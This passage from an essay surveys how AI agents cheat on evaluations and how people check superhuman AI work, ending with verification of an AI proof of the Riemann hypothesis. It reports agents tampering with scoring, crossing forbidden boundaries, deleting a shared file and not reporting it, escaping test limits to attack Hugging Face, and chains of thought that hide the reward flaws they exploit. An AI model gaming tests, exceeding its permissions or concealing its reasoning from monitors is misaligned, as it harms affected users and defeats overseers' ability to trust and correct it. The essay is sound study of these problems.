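Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, shows how common cheating is on more ordinary tasks. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, which it kept private so they wouldn't end up in training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, a user asked an agent to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

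| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The table comes from Gray Swan's results as reported by Faisal and by InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors"). OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest.

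Capability could explain part of the pattern. The most capable models cluster near the top, and a weak agent may delete somebody's file because it didn't check who was using it. Google's two models differ by almost 55 percentage points, and the worse one is from its line of smaller, cheaper models. But capability doesn't explain the order at the top, where Claude Fable 5.2 cheats about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra despite scoring slightly higher on Anthropic's capability index. That gap might not mean much, since each scenario counts for 4% of the total, and a single scenario in which Claude always cheated would account for the difference.

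Training is the better explanation for the grouping by company. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI expanded the training that rewards models for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken. Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that more capable models discover more complicated ways to cheat, so higher capability alone wouldn't obviously have reduced cheating. To separate the effects of capability and training, a developer would have to give models of different sizes the same post-training, give one model several kinds of post-training, and run Gray Swan's scenarios on all of them.

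A low rate on these scenarios doesn't guarantee good behaviour on others. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted how often models broke the rules of its hacking tests without being prompted to cheat. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the model it used to check the records may miss some cases. All five leading models tested cheated, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked about it afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

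Cheating for a higher score is familiar human behaviour, and the text models learn from is full of people who do it. But students want high scores because of what they lead to, such as a degree or a job. If a model came to want high scores for their own sake, few people would share that aim. InternetUA reports that Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. On the human-derived view, the cheating taught the models that they were bad characters, so explicitly asking them to cheat should prevent the worse misbehaviour, as it did in Anthropic's earlier experiment. If the misbehaviour persisted whenever it raised the score, whatever the instructions implied about the Assistant, the alien-mind view would explain it better.

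## Whether people can follow the reasoning and results of the strongest systems

Gray Swan's testers could mark a run as cheating because they understood both the task and what the agent had done. They may find this harder as agents become more capable than the people who check them. One old argument is that nobody can expect to predict what a much smarter mind will do.

### Predicting a stronger player

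The argument began as a rule about fiction, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *What is Vinge's principle?* says that "characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors", because an author would have to be that smart to know what such a character would do.

Yudkowsky applied the rule to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself, according to *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all its moves. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether a person couldn't work through the program's calculations on paper. In principle a person could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million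 positions a second, so someone who managed one position a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce a second of its search.

The argument concerns moves, and outcomes are much easier to predict. Under the standard chess rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of

1 / (1 + 10ˣ), with *x* = −*d*/400,

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With an 800-point advantage, the expected score is about 0.99. Suppose a spectator can guess the stronger player's next move 60% of the time. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in 750 million, yet the same spectator can be almost certain who will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* therefore rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours.

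But Deep Blue's programmers could foresee the outcome because they had written the goal into the program. Nobody writes a language model's goals this way, so we can forecast what a superintelligence would bring about only as well as we know its goals.

Chess is also confined to a board. Yudkowsky (2015) notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do in the game, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the pieces. OpenAI thought it had set similar limits on its agents during a hacking test, but they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. In the hardest case, people don't know all the rules of the domain and might not recognise a solution even if they saw it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to giving an 11th-century reader the blueprint for an air conditioner.

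An unpredictable AI isn't necessarily smarter than people are, since its reasoning may merely be alien to them. According to Arbital's entry on uncontainability, an AI could surprise people because it searches among strategies they have trouble thinking of, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

### Finding an answer and checking it

People can often check an answer that they could not have found. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 might take dozens of divisions. If somebody suggests 83 and 97, you can check the answer with one multiplication, without knowing how they found it or whether they are honest.

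Medieval engineers couldn't have checked an air conditioner's blueprint, but they could have felt the cold air from a working machine. Testing the result this way works for products that are safe to try. It is much less useful for a plan that people can carry out only once, or one that goes well for ten years before it goes badly. For such plans, people would like to check the reasoning too.

### What a chain of thought reveals

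A model's chain of thought may leave out what led to its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model.

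They also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn the reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of their chains of thought. Claude's false account of how it adds 36 and 59 is a similar failure, although Claude gave that account after it had answered.

These hints were easy to use, however, since a model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down. Later in 2025, METR's researchers used clues that took real work to exploit, and the models' chains of thought nearly always showed when they had used them. Earlier that year, OpenAI had found that an AI monitor caught about 95% of cheating on programming tasks when it could read the chain of thought, compared with about 60% when it could see only the agent's actions and outputs. An incomplete record of a model's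 reasoning can still be very useful, particularly if the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

A chain of thought can also become hard to read. An early version of DeepSeek's R1, trained purely by reinforcement learning, mixed languages in its reasoning. Rewarding it for sticking to one language fixed this but slightly reduced its performance. Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models in 2025 and found that many wrote passages neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a clear answer. The passages became less readable on harder questions. One model's accuracy fell by 53% when it had to answer using only the readable parts, which suggests that it relied on the unreadable parts too. But when Jose had models attempt the same questions repeatedly, the less readable attempts were no more likely to be right, so it isn't clear how much the unreadable passages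 helped.

The alien-mind view predicts this decline in readability under heavy reinforcement learning. The Claude models in Jose's study were an exception, so this kind of training doesn't inevitably produce gibberish. All of these figures come from models at least a year old.

OpenAI has tried to protect its models' chains of thought by not training on what they contain. If training scores only the result, a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. Pachocki explains that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly because showing it would have created pressure to make it presentable. OpenAI also wanted to make it harder for competitors to train their models on it.

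Pachocki now gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on these records less:

1. Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs and with the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
3. Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning.

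The third reason undermines the most reassuring result from 2025. METR's clues appeared in chains of thought because the models had to write in order to use them. As models get better at reasoning without writing, they need to write for fewer tasks. Lindsey's report that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves far more without writing supports Pachocki on this point.

According to Pachocki, OpenAI's evaluations show that its ability to rely on chains of thought is "progressively diminishing", though the company still finds them critical for studying models in GPT-6 Astra's class. The essay gives no figures, so readers can't tell whether monitors now miss slightly more bad behaviour or most of it. Pachocki sees promise in training monitors that read a network's activations alongside its text.

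### Superhuman results that people can read

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If superhuman results were generally unintelligible, people should have trouble following these solutions.

On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A square matrix of complex numbers always maps some line into itself. The problem is whether, in infinitely many dimensions, every bounded linear operator similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. Claude's paper constructs an operator on a separable Hilbert space that has no such subspace. The Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer checks. The paper is short enough for a specialist to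 read, even if the process that found the example was strange.

People have also rewritten AI-generated proofs to make them clearer. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* points in a network takes about *n*³ steps, and computer scientists widely assumed that no method could lower the exponent. An internal Anthropic model disproved this. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened its proof for their October paper, which gives an exponent of 2.9995. With a million points, and ignoring constant factors, this saves less than 1% of the steps, so the result matters for theory rather than for practical route-finding.

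In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast method for finding a network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects the whole network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. You can't simplify an argument much without understanding it, so this case counts against the idea that the best AI results are beyond human understanding.

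OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, was a harder test. It shows that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, including Michael Douglas and David Gross, accepted the computer-checked proof in November but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. The criticism was serious, but it also shows that the proof was not very alien, since experts could identify its human sources.

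People can sometimes build on a system's result as well as follow it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. A week later, human researchers adapted the counterexample's main technique and disproved another major conjecture, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports.

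### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is the strongest candidate for a superhuman result that people can't understand. It concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer among larger numbers at a predictable average rate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the usual formula for estimating that count is off by about 38,000. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is equivalent to the claim that the formula's error in counting the primes up to *x* never exceeds a constant times √*x* ln *x*.

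On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and came without a paper. Lean usually appeals to mathematicians because it lets them build on a result without repeatedly rechecking it by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge claimed a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke and that it has only 60,000.

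The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had made four checks:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it before the proof existed.
2. All the code compiles. Dozens of people got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement, and not one with the same name and a different meaning. Two independent programs compared them.
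4. Lean's own checker and several others, by different programmers in different languages, accept the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of the independent checkers checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found no errors. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland reports on the proof's page of verification files (Sutherland, 2026) that the main theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms.

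If each of six checkers had a one in a thousand chance of accepting a faulty proof, and their failures were independent, the chance that all six would accept it would be one in a billion billion. The true chance is higher, because the programs implement the same logic and their authors could have made the same mistake. Even so, a proof that all six accept is far less doubtful than most long proofs that only people have checked.

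Of the four checks, only the first can't be done by a program. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a certificate guarantees that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the statement means what you think it means. For example, Lean's library sets 1/0 equal to 0 for convenience. If you asked an AI to prove in Lean that some number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0, it could correctly answer *x* = 0, even though no number satisfies that equation in ordinary arithmetic.

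A written proof can also differ from the formal proof that accompanies it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution didn't correspond to the written argument. In such a case, the theorem can be correct even though nobody has verified the argument people read.

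### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has done much to promote Lean, said of the Riemann proof, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him alongside Alpöge, who guided the work but had not mastered all of it, and who admitted that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

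The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or to be responsible for it, which was fair on the first day. The association also wrote that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. This complaint is weaker because the same is true of any long proof. The Lean community published its certificate about three hours later.

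The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand. A reader can check an ordinary proof without having to trust anyone, at least in principle, whereas a reader of the Lean proof has to trust software. They are right that something is missing, but "empty" is too strong, because mathematicians can now safely use the many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Even before AI, mathematicians relied on proofs too long for one person, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which about a hundred mathematicians wrote across thousands of pages. De Toffoli and Duede also accept that mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own specialities.

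A human proof isn't necessarily easier to check, either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

People who have only a verified proof lose the ability to use its ideas for something else. The mathematicians who adapted the unit distance argument needed to know how it worked, and a certificate wouldn't have helped them. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the Riemann proof was so long, broad and rough that it was impossible to say whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere. The mathematician Terence Tao wants the profession to give less credit for being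 first and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result and finding the right proof of it.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this work went quickly at first. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A more readable version has 300,000 lines. Rubinstein used three AI models to write a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory.

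An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts. The first shows that certain weighted sums over primes stay below a limit over long stretches of numbers. The second shows that a counterexample to the hypothesis would eventually push such a sum above that limit, which rules out counterexamples on one side of a line. The third uses a known symmetry to rule them out on the other side. The second and third parts use well-understood methods, and the difficulty is in the first.

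People don't yet have a full human-readable account of that first part. Rubinstein's guide reduces it to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the rest, but also leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound. So two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians could explain how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the new estimate, but not why the estimate holds. Still, the proof shrank by more than 99% in five days because most of it was clutter, so it would be premature to call the remainder inscrutable in principle.

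The proof also doesn't seem to come from an alien mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, described it as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador writes that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's deep search. Zador isn't a mathematician, and people may discover something stranger when they understand the hard estimate. For now, the proof seems to combine more human ideas than any human could have kept track of. That fits the human-derived view, and it also shows that a result made of familiar parts can still be very hard to understand.

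### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, is a better source of non-human ideas because it learned chess entirely from games against itself. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find concepts in its network that strong human players didn't have, and to teach those concepts to such players.

The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for patterns in the network's activations that separated the two. They kept only the candidate concepts that another network could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games. For each remaining concept, they picked positions in which it affected the best move.

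Four top grandmasters first tried to solve some of these positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's choice more often in the new positions, though some improved much more than others. Many of the moves broke with the usual principles of good play. The grandmasters had no name for the concepts they were learning and had to pick them up from examples.

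This is the most direct evidence that people can learn something a superhuman system worked out without being taught by humans. But the sample was very small, at four players, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to the puzzles. The researchers had also discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn. The study therefore shows that the best human players can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but it doesn't measure how much they can't learn.

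### Why mathematics may be the easy case

A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. If an AI with the goal of harming us proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, mathematicians could check the proof without knowing anything about the AI's goals.

Advice is harder to check. If an AI recommends a way to reorganize a country's electricity grid, engineers can check its calculations, but whether the plan is good also depends on what people will do, what the AI has left out, and what happens in ten years. An AI trying to gain power might also give excellent advice until people trusted it. People would need to know why it recommended a plan, and their main evidence would be its chain of thought, which OpenAI is finding to be a less reliable record.

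Mathematicians also had unusual advantages with the Riemann hypothesis. They had agreed on what the problem meant long before anyone solved it, and dozens of people set aside other work to check the answer. Torres notes that nobody had yet run the same tests on many of the results OpenAI released in October. An AI company's agents take far more actions in a day than there are famous theorems, and few of those actions will get such close scrutiny.

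Some practical work can be checked by proof, as mathematics is. A bank could demand a formal proof that its payment software never credits the same transfer twice, and then it wouldn't matter much whether a person or an AI wrote the code. But somebody first has to state the condition in a formal language such as Lean, and nobody knows how to do that for a condition like "this plan won't hurt anyone."
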